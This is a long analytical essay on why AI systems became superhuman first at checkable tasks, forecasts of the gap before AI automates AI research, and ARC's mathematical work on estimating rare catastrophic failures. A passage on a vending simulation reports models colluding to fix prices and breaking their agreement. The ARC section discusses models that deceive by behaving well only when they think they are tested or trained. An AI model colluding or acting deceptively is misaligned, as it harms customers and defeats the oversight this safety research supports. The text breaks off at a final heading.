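OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations, including legal briefs and sales forecasts. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that the best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of 220 tasks.

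That is close to parity with a competent professional, though not with the best in each field. The tasks also leave out much of an office job. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that the models do well on separate, well-defined projects. An employee often has to find out what the project is and who needs to agree to it before starting.

Models have improved since, but the newest results mostly compare them with each other. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and says it scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal test with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that the model answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and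 the attempts independent, that would mean about 91% accuracy on each attempt. This is accurate enough to save an analyst time, but someone still has to check for mistakes.

Models score lower under stricter marking. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, found in September that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on only 31% of attempts at a test of reasoning about professional documents, compared with 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the company's own version of GDPval, the newer model scored about 45 Elo points lower than the older one, which on the usual Elo formula means losing about 56% of direct comparisons with it. These results are compatible with models nearly matching professionals on GDPval, because a professional's report can also miss a requirement and still be the better of two.

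An expert's verdict is an expensive training signal because it takes hours of paid reading. A written list of criteria is cheaper because another model can apply it, but a model trained on the list may learn to meet those criteria and neglect whatever the list leaves out. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides and spreadsheets. Scoring the advice on the slides is much harder, and a client may not find out for years whether it was sound.

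### Running a small business

Running a shop requires many ordinary decisions that have to fit together over months. In Vending-Bench 2, made by the testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent has to manage stock and prices and deal with hostile suppliers, and the headline score is the average of five runs.

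In a version of the vending simulation where models compete, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models could email each other under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices once they learned that their machines would share a street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The models kept their businesses going for the whole year, but a human manager could be prosecuted for fixing prices with rivals.

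Andon Labs also runs real businesses this way. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while people helped with ordering and restocking for a fee. The company has since moved on to shops and cafés. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune, "I don't actually think humans can do much better," according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months*. Testing this founder's opinion of his own systems would require giving experienced shop managers the same premises, budget and staff.

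Profit is easy to measure, and a simulation can cover a year of trading in much less than a year. Results from real shops take longer, but *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) describes turning the shops' operating histories into repeatable tests. Developers could train models on such results, though they would have to penalise price-fixing separately because it increases profit.

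## Why some skills come first, and how long the gap may last

A shop simulation, a proof checker and a debate audience can all score an AI system, but they differ greatly in speed and price. The table below lists the main tasks covered so far, roughly in order of the level that the best systems have reached.

| Task | Level in late 2026 | Check | Delay before feedback | Cost of a failed attempt |
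|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving stated theorems | Superhuman on some famous conjectures | A proof assistant | Seconds to hours | Computing time |
| Changing a stranger's mind in a short text chat | Superhuman against the debaters and canvassers who took part | The listener's own rating | About 14 minutes | Under £3 in pay |
| Porting a well-tested program | Superhuman in speed and cost | A compiler and tests | Minutes | Computing time, plus bugs that the tests miss |
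| Designing protein binders | Better than typical campaigns, but without a controlled comparison | A laboratory measurement | Days to weeks | Making and testing a protein |
| Forecasting events a few months ahead | About level with the best human teams | The event itself | Weeks to months | Little, in a tournament |
| Breaking into computers | At least a competent professional | Whether the attacker gets in | Almost none | Little in a simulation, possibly serious harm outside it |
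| Self-contained office work | About level with a professional | An expert's comparison | Hours | The expert's time |
| Open-ended AI research | Below the standard of a leading conference | Expert reviewers | Days to months | Thousands of dollars |
| Choosing questions and building theories | Unknown | Whether the ideas prove useful | Years or decades | Years of a researcher's work |

Nobody has measured these tasks on a single scale, so their exact order means little. Tasks that a machine can check are near the top of the ranking, but so is persuasion, where the only check is a person's opinion. Persuasion and theorem proving can both be scored quickly and inexpensively. Most tasks further down take longer to score or need an expert to judge them. Breaking into computers may belong higher, since nobody has compared the best models with the best human intruders.

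### How a score becomes a skill

A language model first learns by imitating text that people wrote. This gives it a wide range of skills, but imitation alone tends to leave it near the level of the people it imitates. Reinforcement learning can take it further:

1. Developers give the model a problem whose answer a machine can check. The model makes many attempts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random.
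2. The checker gives each attempt a mark, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The training software compares each mark with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts above the average become more likely and attempts below it become less likely.
5. The developers repeat this with many other problems, and add harder ones as the model improves.

Suppose 4 of 64 attempts at a problem are right. The average mark is 0.0625, so each right attempt is 0.9375 above it and each wrong one is 0.0625 below it. The rare successes therefore have a strong effect on the model. If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing, so training works only on problems the model can solve some of the time.

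None of these steps needs a person who could have solved the problem. The checker only has to recognise a solution, which is often much easier than finding one, so human ability doesn't limit how skilled the AI can become.

The model also has to reach problems it could hardly ever solve at the start. If a proof has ten hard steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the proof in one attempt out of 1,024. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate to 90% per step, it completes the proof 35% of the time. With thirty such steps, the same improvement takes it from about one success in a billion attempts to one in 24, which is frequent enough to learn from. The model can therefore work up to problems that nobody has shown it how to solve.

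This method became standard in 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that all major general-purpose models were using it to improve their reasoning, with striking gains where answers are easy to verify. The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to about 25% between January and October 2025, largely without bigger training runs.

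### Hilton's forecast

Jacob Hilton, a theoretical alignment researcher, turned this into a forecast in 2025. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, he thought it plausible that AI would become vastly superhuman at mathematics between 2029 and 2033, but still do worse than people at most white-collar jobs for several years afterwards. He deliberately left out the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, or that a catastrophe or an agreed slowdown would intervene.

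Hilton's argument starts from automatic checking. Programs became superhuman at board games and video games with fairly little research effort once their play could be scored automatically with little compute. Mathematics can be scored this way too, because a formal proof is either valid or not. But a fixed collection of problems that people have already solved cannot take a model far beyond human ability, so he thought two more things were necessary.

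One is a way to generate new problems automatically. These problems have to cover most of the mathematics people care about and get harder in small steps, so that the model always has some it can sometimes solve. Hilton thought existing language models with careful instructions might be enough to generate them.

The other is reliable translation from ordinary mathematical language into a formal one. Without it, a model could get high marks for persuasive but faulty prose, and it would be hard to capture what mathematicians find interesting using only problems that were formal from the start. Translation mistakes are dangerous because they can raise the model's score. If a translator accidentally gives a problem two contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows, and the model gets full marks for a proof that has nothing to do with the original question. Hilton considered translation basically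 a coding problem, not far beyond the models of the time.

He expected other work to lag because its feedback is expensive. AI companies could eventually pay for data on long, vaguely specified tasks, but he thought building the infrastructure might take them two to five years or more. As a rough check, he put AI companies' revenue at about 0.01% of world output. If that share grew tenfold in four years, as OpenAI projected for its own revenue, and tenfold again in the next four, it would reach about 1% in 2033, making AI an enormous industry but still a small part of the economy.

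### What his readers replied

One reader doubted that formal proofs were behind the gold-medal results of July 2025. He guessed that companies had instead taught AI systems to check informal proofs more reliably. Such a checker might also work on software engineering and other tasks that are fairly easy to check, in which case AI progress in those fields would closely follow progress in mathematics. Hilton shared the doubt about formal proofs, but suspected that the training still relied on known answers, which don't exist for unsolved problems.

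The results since then give some support to both. OpenAI's August proofs began as informal arguments, which the model later translated into Lean, so a system can evidently make discoveries without working formally throughout. But specialists still had to find the faulty papers in the First Proof test, which suggests that AI could not yet check informal work reliably enough to replace human checkers.

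The same reader thought Hilton's conclusion might depend heavily on his decision to leave out AI-driven acceleration. Systems that are cheap, fast and superhuman at everything easy to check would write much of the code for AI research and run some of its smaller experiments. The reader estimated that fully automating research engineering could make AI progress about three times as fast, though that would also require some skills that are harder to check. Superhuman skill at checkable tasks would therefore shorten the wait for other skills. He still found a gap of several years plausible, and more so if the gap ends when AI does all of AI research than if it ends when AI does most office jobs.

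Another reader pointed out that the set of checkable tasks can grow. Some industries may already be able to state their design problems mathematically, but build and test prototypes because hiring a mathematician for ten years would cost more. If solving such a problem became as easy as stating it, they might try dozens of designs a day for $1,000, instead of spending six months and $50,000 on one prototype. The reader could not name such an industry, though another suggested protein design as a comparison. Hilton agreed that businesses would reshape their work to suit AI, but thought this might take longer than AI would need to catch up anyway.

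### Is a superhuman prover a superhuman programmer?

A stronger claim in another reply was that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. This claim relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic showing that proofs and programs have the same structure. A mathematical statement corresponds to a type, which describes what a program takes in and gives back, and a proof of the statement corresponds to a program of that type.

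A constructive proof shows how to build the thing it claims exists. For example, a constructive proof that every list of numbers can be put in increasing order contains a method for sorting lists. Anyone who writes the proof has also written a sorting program.

The correspondence is weaker for the proofs mathematicians usually write. These proofs often show that something exists by deriving a contradiction from its absence, which gives no way of finding it. Lean's three standard axioms allow such proofs, so a Lean proof doesn't always contain a usable program. The reader allowed for this by tentatively limiting the claim to constructive mathematics.

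Even a constructive proof may contain a very slow program. For example, a program can sort a list by trying every possible order until it finds the right one. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and trying all of them at a billion a second would take 77 years. To get a fast program, somebody has to include a speed requirement in the statement to be proved.

Someone also has to write the formal statement to be proved. Sorting takes one line to specify, but nobody knows how to state formally that an app should be pleasant to use. Developers in ordinary companies spend much of their time on questions like that, which is one reason far more code has led to only somewhat more software. So a superhuman prover would probably be superhuman at writing code to a complete formal specification, which is valuable but a small part of programming.

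### Other explanations for the order

Mathematics may have come first partly because its answers are easy to check, but the large supply of mathematics and code on the web must also have helped, since a model has to solve a problem occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve it. However, the web holds far more ordinary prose than mathematics, and thezvi, in *AI #196*, still called AI "remarkably bad" at writing in late November 2026. The supply of text therefore explains how models got started better than it explains how they became more skilled than the people who wrote it.

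Task length also matters, because longer tasks offer more chances to fail and take longer to score. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, separated models that excel at automatically scored AI research tasks from a "superhuman coder", a system that does everything the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's central estimates were 18 months for handling longer tasks and 6 for working without tests or precise instructions. Jurkovic's were 16 and 3. Two professional forecasters thought the lack of tests and precise instructions was the larger obstacle, estimating 18.3 months for it and 12.7 for longer tasks. All of them gave very wide ranges, and Lifland's for that obstacle ran from under one month to 45.

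Skills also have an advantage if failure does little harm, which is separate from being easy to check. A failed proof wastes some computing time, and the model can try again at once. One of Hilton's readers thought that easy checking and harmless retries might together fully explain why some skills come first. A wedding has only the first advantage, because the couple will know on the day whether the caterer came but can't hold the wedding again. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had proposed the sandwiching experiments in 2021, gave AI about a 20% chance of being able to organise a typical wedding for 100 guests by the end of the year. In August she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that this was still far off because AI was unreliable and had poor judgement.

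Commercial incentives explain the effort AI companies put into coding better than they explain the overall order in which skills improved. Cotra thinks there is a clear commercial incentive to automate wedding planning, yet that skill has lagged. Pure mathematics earns much less, and Hilton thinks companies pursued it mainly because progress was possible, brought them prestige, and taught them things they could use elsewhere.

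The length of the gap probably depends most on how well what a model learns on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. If it carries over well, the later skills arrive soon after the early ones; otherwise, developers have to collect slow, expensive feedback for each later skill. Hilton expected only limited transfer from advanced mathematics, because specialist mathematical skill transfers little even in people. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, Dwarkesh Patel recalls asking three years earlier whether an AI that won Olympiad gold would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson correctly predicted that the medal would be one more benchmark.

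There is newer evidence of more transfer. Paul Christiano cited a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, made up of real freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), the share that AI systems complete acceptably has risen from under 2% to around 40% in a year. Developers may have trained on similar work, so this isn't a clean test of transfer, but it is very fast progress on work that no proof checker can mark. Kinniment and colleagues found that models' judgement in research has improved less.

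Fast scoring that uses few resources best explains which skills rank at the top of the table. Scoring uses few resources largely because failed attempts do no harm and can be repeated. The effects of task length and slow feedback are hard to separate because long tasks usually also have slow feedback.

### Today's weaknesses may not last

Recent history suggests that AI will also overtake people at some skills outside mathematics and code, and plans should allow for that. In 2021 language models could not reliably do arithmetic and could write only short pieces of code. In 2023 some people became experts at wording requests so that models would perform well, but within a few years newer models had made most of that expertise unnecessary.

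Weaknesses in mathematics are also shrinking. Within a week of publishing the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi. The shorter proof is still very long and isn't an explanation, but a specialist could read through it.

This makes it risky to build a project around a division of labour between people and AI that has to last for years, even though it doesn't show which skill will come next or when. AI may be able to do the people's part of the work by the time the project has found the best way to use AI for the rest.

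### How the forecasts have done

Hilton's 2029 estimate for mathematics already looks too late. No system meets his full standard yet, but one has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and 2029 is more than two years away. One of his readers offered to bet on superhuman AI mathematicians by the end of 2026, at roughly even odds or better. Another recalled a fictional scenario from February 2025 in which Google DeepMind solved a Millennium Prize problem almost entirely with AI during 2025 or 2026. The scenario had the wrong company, and a mathematician steered Claude's proof, but it was closer to what happened than most serious forecasts.

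Cotra's record covers more fields. For 2026 she made a cautious and an ambitious prediction in each of five areas, which she expected to come true with probabilities of about 80% and 20%. By 13 August the results were:

- **Mathematics:** Several AI systems had perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, including the hardest problem. For the ambitious prediction, a paper good enough for a top journal, AI had done the mathematics but perhaps could not explain it well enough.
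- **Playing games:** Claude had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, not far from what a ten-year-old would need. AI was still well below top players at a harder card game.
- **Making games:** AI could probably produce a passable two-hour interactive story, but not a really good one.
- **Video:** A coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph request had not yet appeared but seemed likely by December.
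- **Logistics:** It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and it could not organise the wedding.

Cotra concluded that AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, a little ahead in games, and roughly on schedule in video and logistics. Overall, AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She noted that her tasks were chosen to be easy to specify, which favours AI. Even among these tasks, the order is close to what we would expect if AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm.

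### When AI might do all of AI research

The gap that matters most for safety starts when AI systems become superhuman at checkable tasks and ends when they can do all of AI research without people. The best-known forecasts of when it will end come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines two milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI coding tools. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI so good at research as a whole that the company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

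They used to predict when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon such a system would need. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies. They take the speed-up, subtract one, and assume that the remainder keeps doubling. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5. After three doublings it is 4, and the engineers work five times as fast. The speed-up is easier to relate to the milestone than a time horizon is, but companies find it difficult to measure.

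The forecasts had barely changed by August. METR then published a report on its investigation inside Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI, and was confident that it did not come from faster growth in computing power.

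This surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

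Christiano reached a similar view. On 10 November, in the second of his three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he then asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He considers the two fields similar, though machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power. It also gets much more money and attention than mathematics. According to Infobae, he put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from about 50% two months earlier. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

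These forecasts rely heavily on the same METR report, so they are not independent. The public can't see most of the report's best evidence because Anthropic removed it, saying it would help other companies go faster. METR also warned that the index behind its estimate measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. This is the most important weakness for estimating the length of the gap, because faster progress on checkable tasks is evidence that the gap will begin soon, but only indirect evidence that it will end soon.

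Other signs suggest that people are still necessary. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. At OpenAI, agents took on more work at every stage of research between January and August, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that they rarely did high-level planning. Naam argues that AI Futures' forecasts greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark. thezvi expects rapid progress but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

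The professional forecasters whom Lifland and Jurkovic consulted in April 2025 were much more cautious. Their median forecast for a superhuman coder alone was 2033. That forecast is now old, and none of the three forecasters had seen how quickly AI would improve at mathematics.

### How long the gap may be

Some advocates of mathematical safety work predicted in 2026 that an OpenAI model would be close to a complete proof oracle by the first quarter of 2027. Such a model would prove or disprove almost any well-stated mathematical claim more efficiently than anyone except perhaps one expert. They compared this with AI Futures' median forecasts of June 2028 for the automated coder and December 2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. Counting from March 2027, AI would be able to take over the coding 15 months later and the research 21 months later.

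The November update removes much of that time. The next table shows the gap to a superhuman AI researcher, in months, for several pairs of dates. July 2030 represents Lifland's earlier median, and the two 2027 dates represent the group's newer view.

| Proof oracle arrives | Researcher in July 2027 | Researcher in December 2027 | Researcher in December 2028 | Researcher in July 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
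| November 2026 | 8 | 13 | 25 | 44 |
| March 2027 | 4 | 9 | 21 | 40 |
| September 2027 | No gap | 3 | 15 | 34 |

A six-month delay in the proof oracle would hardly matter if the researcher arrives in 2030, but it would eliminate the gap if the researcher arrives in July 2027. Such a delay is quite possible. thezvi's *AI #189* reports that OpenAI's October release solved 90 of the top 500 open mathematical problems, or 18%. That is remarkable progress, but it doesn't show that the model can settle almost anything, even if many of the other 410 are also beyond any mathematician.

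The two dates also tend to move together. Better training methods and more computing power would bring both forward, while an agreed pause would probably delay both. The proof oracle might also help the researcher arrive sooner. Suppose the remaining work on AI research skills would take 24 months at a steady pace. At double the speed it would take 12 months, and at the threefold speed that Hilton's reader suggested for automated engineering, it would take 8. Any work that AI can't speed up would lengthen these times. If 6 of the 24 months are spent on such experiments, a threefold speed-up of the rest still leaves 12 months.

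The older breakdown of obstacles gives a similar answer. Lifland's central estimates from April 2025 add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 pace, or about 21 months at twice that pace. The professional forecasters' estimates add up to 74.6 months, or about 37 months at twice the pace. Adding central estimates is a rough method. The estimates also start from a benchmark rather than a proof oracle, and they cover coding but not the rest of research.

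The gap therefore seems more likely to last between a few months and two years than the several years Hilton described, mainly because AI has begun to speed up its own development, which he deliberately left out. The gap could still last longer if research judgement turns out to need slow feedback that nobody can speed up, or if companies agree to slow down.

For safety work, preparation time matters as much as the length of the gap. If a project starts writing its problems in formal language only when the proof oracle arrives, and this takes a year, it will have three months left in a 15-month gap and none in a nine-month gap.

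## Proof-finding AI for alignment theory

Suppose a safety researcher could use a proof oracle today for $1 a query. The researcher could not ask whether a model will ever deceive its users, because nobody has defined deception mathematically. They could ask something precise, such as whether any prompt makes the model print a certain string of text, but the answer may have no proof short enough to find. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different thousand-token prompts. Unless something in the model's structure rules out most of them at once, the only way to prove that none produces the string is to try them all.

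The oracle would be more useful for questions about methods, such as whether a proposed test detects a certain fault in every network of a given type. One such proof could cover many models. To benefit from the oracle, safety researchers therefore need a supply of such questions that are precisely stated and worth answering.

### Preparing the questions

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, an essay from December 2024, urged theorists to start preparing now. Its author, an undergraduate, expected AI to write near-superhuman proofs in Lean within months but to remain poor at long projects. During that period, posing problems would be harder than solving them. The author wanted theorists to agree on formal definitions for every field they draw on and to write 100 to 1,000 questions each, so that nobody wasted the first week or two wondering what to ask. The author also wanted them to accept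 only formal proofs, because models tended to hide the flaws in proofs they could not finish.

At $1 a query, even the longest of these lists would cost only $1,000 to run. The obstacle was expressing the questions in Lean. The author spent a few weeks learning the language and found that its users had not yet formalised most of the objects involved, including probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria (outcomes of a game that no player can improve on alone). A project to add them soon grew too big for one student, and the winter break ended.

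The forecast was more than a year too early, but AI can now do much of the work that the student couldn't do. OpenAI's model translated its own August proofs into Lean, and a formal proof of Valiant's conjecture has to include definitions of the complexity classes being compared. Researchers still have to agree on the definitions, because a theorem about one group's idea of a safe agent may be useless to a group with a different idea.

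In May 2026 an advocate of mathematical safety work argued for spending much more on it, assuming that a proof oracle would arrive well before AI could do all of AI research. Ordinary methods may be enough if alignment turns out to be easy, but if it is hard, guarantees will be much more valuable, and AI will have made them easier to produce. Yet the advocate knew of almost nobody building tools that could use more than $100 million of computing credits to produce mathematics useful for safety. An estimate from GPT-5.5 Pro put the total funding received by the main groups in the area at $105–145 million, including $79 million for one programme, Safeguarded AI. That total is at most 0.4% of the $37–100 billion that the advocate expected philanthropists would soon have to give each year.

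Both figures are weak, since one is a chatbot's estimate and the other is a guess about future donations. Still, computing power could produce far more proofs than anyone has questions for. OpenAI's ten August results cost about $200 each in tokens, not counting failures. At ten times that price, $100 million would buy 50,000 results, and nobody has a list of 50,000 theorems that would make AI safer. The advocate also thought people and institutions were scarcer than money.

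### Predicting failures too rare to see

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley has the best-developed programme of this kind. It has eight employees, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Romanian outlet Antena 3. Hilton is its vice-president of research, and Paul Christiano has returned as its executive director. ARC wants to use a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to calculate how often the model will do something catastrophic.

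Testing alone is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model fails on one request in a billion, a service with a billion requests a day would have about one failure a day, but a million random tests would have only a 0.1% chance of including one. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about three billion tests (solving (1 − 10⁻⁹)^*n* = 0.05 for *n*). At one cent a test, that would cost $30 million and turn up about three failures on average, too few to measure the rate well.

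A calculation that uses the model's structure can estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe with far fewer tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions at once. If each condition holds on one request in a thousand, all three hold on one in a billion. A researcher who tested for each condition 100,000 times would see it about 100 times, and could estimate the combined probability to within about 17%. Reaching the same accuracy by testing for the catastrophe directly would take about 33 billion tests.

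This works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true rate is one in a thousand, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a million. ARC therefore needs an explanation of how the network's parts are related. An algorithm would deduce the estimate from this explanation. ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanation, which could be as large as the network and just as unreadable.

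In a June 2026 post for ARC, its researcher Mike Winer describes how the whole plan would work:

1. Watch a model's training and detect structure as it forms.
2. Turn that structure into an explanation that an estimating algorithm can use.
3. Estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe on the kinds of input it will meet.
4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

ARC wants to observe training because the finished weights may not reveal enough. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that nobody can, in a practical amount of time, learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were that obscure, studying them after training would be no more informative than running the network.

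Christiano also hopes explanations will help researchers predict how a model behaves when conditions change. A model might answer truthfully because it aims to be truthful, or because it believes it is still in training and that lies would reduce its reward. Its answers during training would look the same in either case. Someone who knew why the model answered truthfully could predict whether it would continue to do so after release.

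### The matching sampling principle

ARC measures its progress against sampling. Averaging a network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of a single output. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for every type of network, some algorithm can do at least as well in about the same time if it is given a short explanation of the particular network. ARC expects a method that always matches sampling to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

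The algorithm has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never relies on the assumption that a network behaves similarly on tested and untested inputs. If a hundred random inputs all produce a 1, sampling suggests that the network nearly always produces a 1. A mechanistic method counts those hundred inputs but relies on the network's structure for the rest. This matters for safety because a deceptive model might behave well on just the sort of input that people test.

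An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version of the conjecture. In this version, a separate algorithm builds the explanation during training and takes about as long as training does. That would roughly double the cost of making a model, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

### What ARC can do so far

ARC's main success is with untrained networks that have random weights. The simplest case is a single neuron that leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. If its inputs follow a standard bell curve, calculus gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this by averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

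Whole networks are harder because each layer changes the distribution of numbers that the next layer receives. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that summarizes this distribution using cumulants, which include each neuron's average, how pairs of neurons vary together, and similar measures for larger groups. The algorithm calculates how each layer changes the cumulants to estimate the network's average output without running any inputs through it.

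Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε² on a network *n* neurons wide. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to *n*/ε² if the number of layers is fixed and the target error is small enough. They tested it on networks 256 neurons wide. For the same amount of computing, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller on networks with four. On networks with eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

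They also estimated how often an output would exceed a threshold, as a simple stand-in for a rare catastrophe. With about as much compute as 5,695 samples require, the method's typical error stayed below 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly as rare as one in 57 million. Even in these toy networks, that much compute is still not enough to accurately estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion failure.

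The larger problem is that the method has no good guarantees for trained networks, which is where any dangerous behaviour would be. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton described earlier work in which methods that use a network's internals also beat simple sampling. The team then moved to simpler models, including random networks, to develop the theory. This is a sensible way to do mathematics, but ARC may not have enough time for it.

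ARC is now offering outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes to improve its method. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, calls trained networks the ultimate goal but "remarkably hard", so the contest begins with random ones. One entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), reports a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference. But it runs every network on the same carefully chosen inputs, so it improves on random sampling without explaining anything about the network. The rules allow this, so a better score may not bring ARC closer to its goal.

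### What AI has contributed

It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from AI. The acknowledgements in the paper by Wu and colleagues name people and funders but no AI system. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* invites entrants to use language models, but most of the leading entrants have not explained their methods. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites an entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. Another entrant, who used several models, could not remember GPT-5.6 Sol finding any significant improvement on its own.

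ARC's researchers use AI extensively in their daily work, according to Christiano, and ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of that work as possible. Antena 3 reports that Winer, who had spent months testing an idea on simplified networks, took a conjecture he couldn't prove to ChatGPT. In 77 seconds, ChatGPT wrote a precise two-page statement of the conjecture. When he asked for a proof or a disproof, it replied that the claim was plausibly true and gave some incomplete arguments. He told it to try harder, and it worked for more than two hours while he supervised eight other AI agents. He then asked it to look harder for counterexamples.

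ChatGPT could state the conjecture so quickly because Winer already knew what he wanted to prove. Its difficulty with the proof suggests that better provers would save ARC time. Winer also thinks the research would be easy to divide among many workers, since different specialists can extend the estimates to different kinds of network. AI agents could take on some of these extensions, and ARC would learn something from each one even if the others failed. However, none of these accounts describes AI producing one of ARC's main results.

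### The mathematicians arriving in 2026

AI's success at mathematics is also prompting mathematicians to move into safety work. Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI's safety team is the best-known case. Antena 3 describes Winer trying to recruit visitors from the University of California, Berkeley. One of them, the statistician Reese Pathak, had spent weeks studying OpenAI's new results, including some on problems he had worked on, and wondered what academic life would be like in a few years. Winer told the visitors that ARC had a 1% chance of helping to save humanity, and that this was probably more important than anything else they could do.

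A mathematician began the 2026 online discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* by warning that top colleagues were joining AI companies without having thought about the danger for even five minutes. The mathematician thought persuading them to stay away would be much easier than directing them into alignment research. About 20 personal conversations had gone well, but largely because the people already trusted each other.

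In the same discussion, the mathematician Lionel Levine announced Math for AI Safety, a public collection of problems. While he was writing a survey paper, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research areas. This is close to the question bank that the 2024 essay called for, except that AI wrote the questions. Mathematicians still have to decide which ones are worth answering, which requires knowing a lot about AI safety.

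Others in the discussion doubted that the field has many good problems to offer. One complained that most are either too hard or badly defined, and a working mathematician agreed. For example, some theories of rational choice need to say what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. Nobody can prove much about this until somebody answers the philosophical question of what such reasoning should look like. Many of the new arrivals may spend their first months looking for a suitable problem, though it is too early to say what they will achieve.

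### How likely ARC is to succeed

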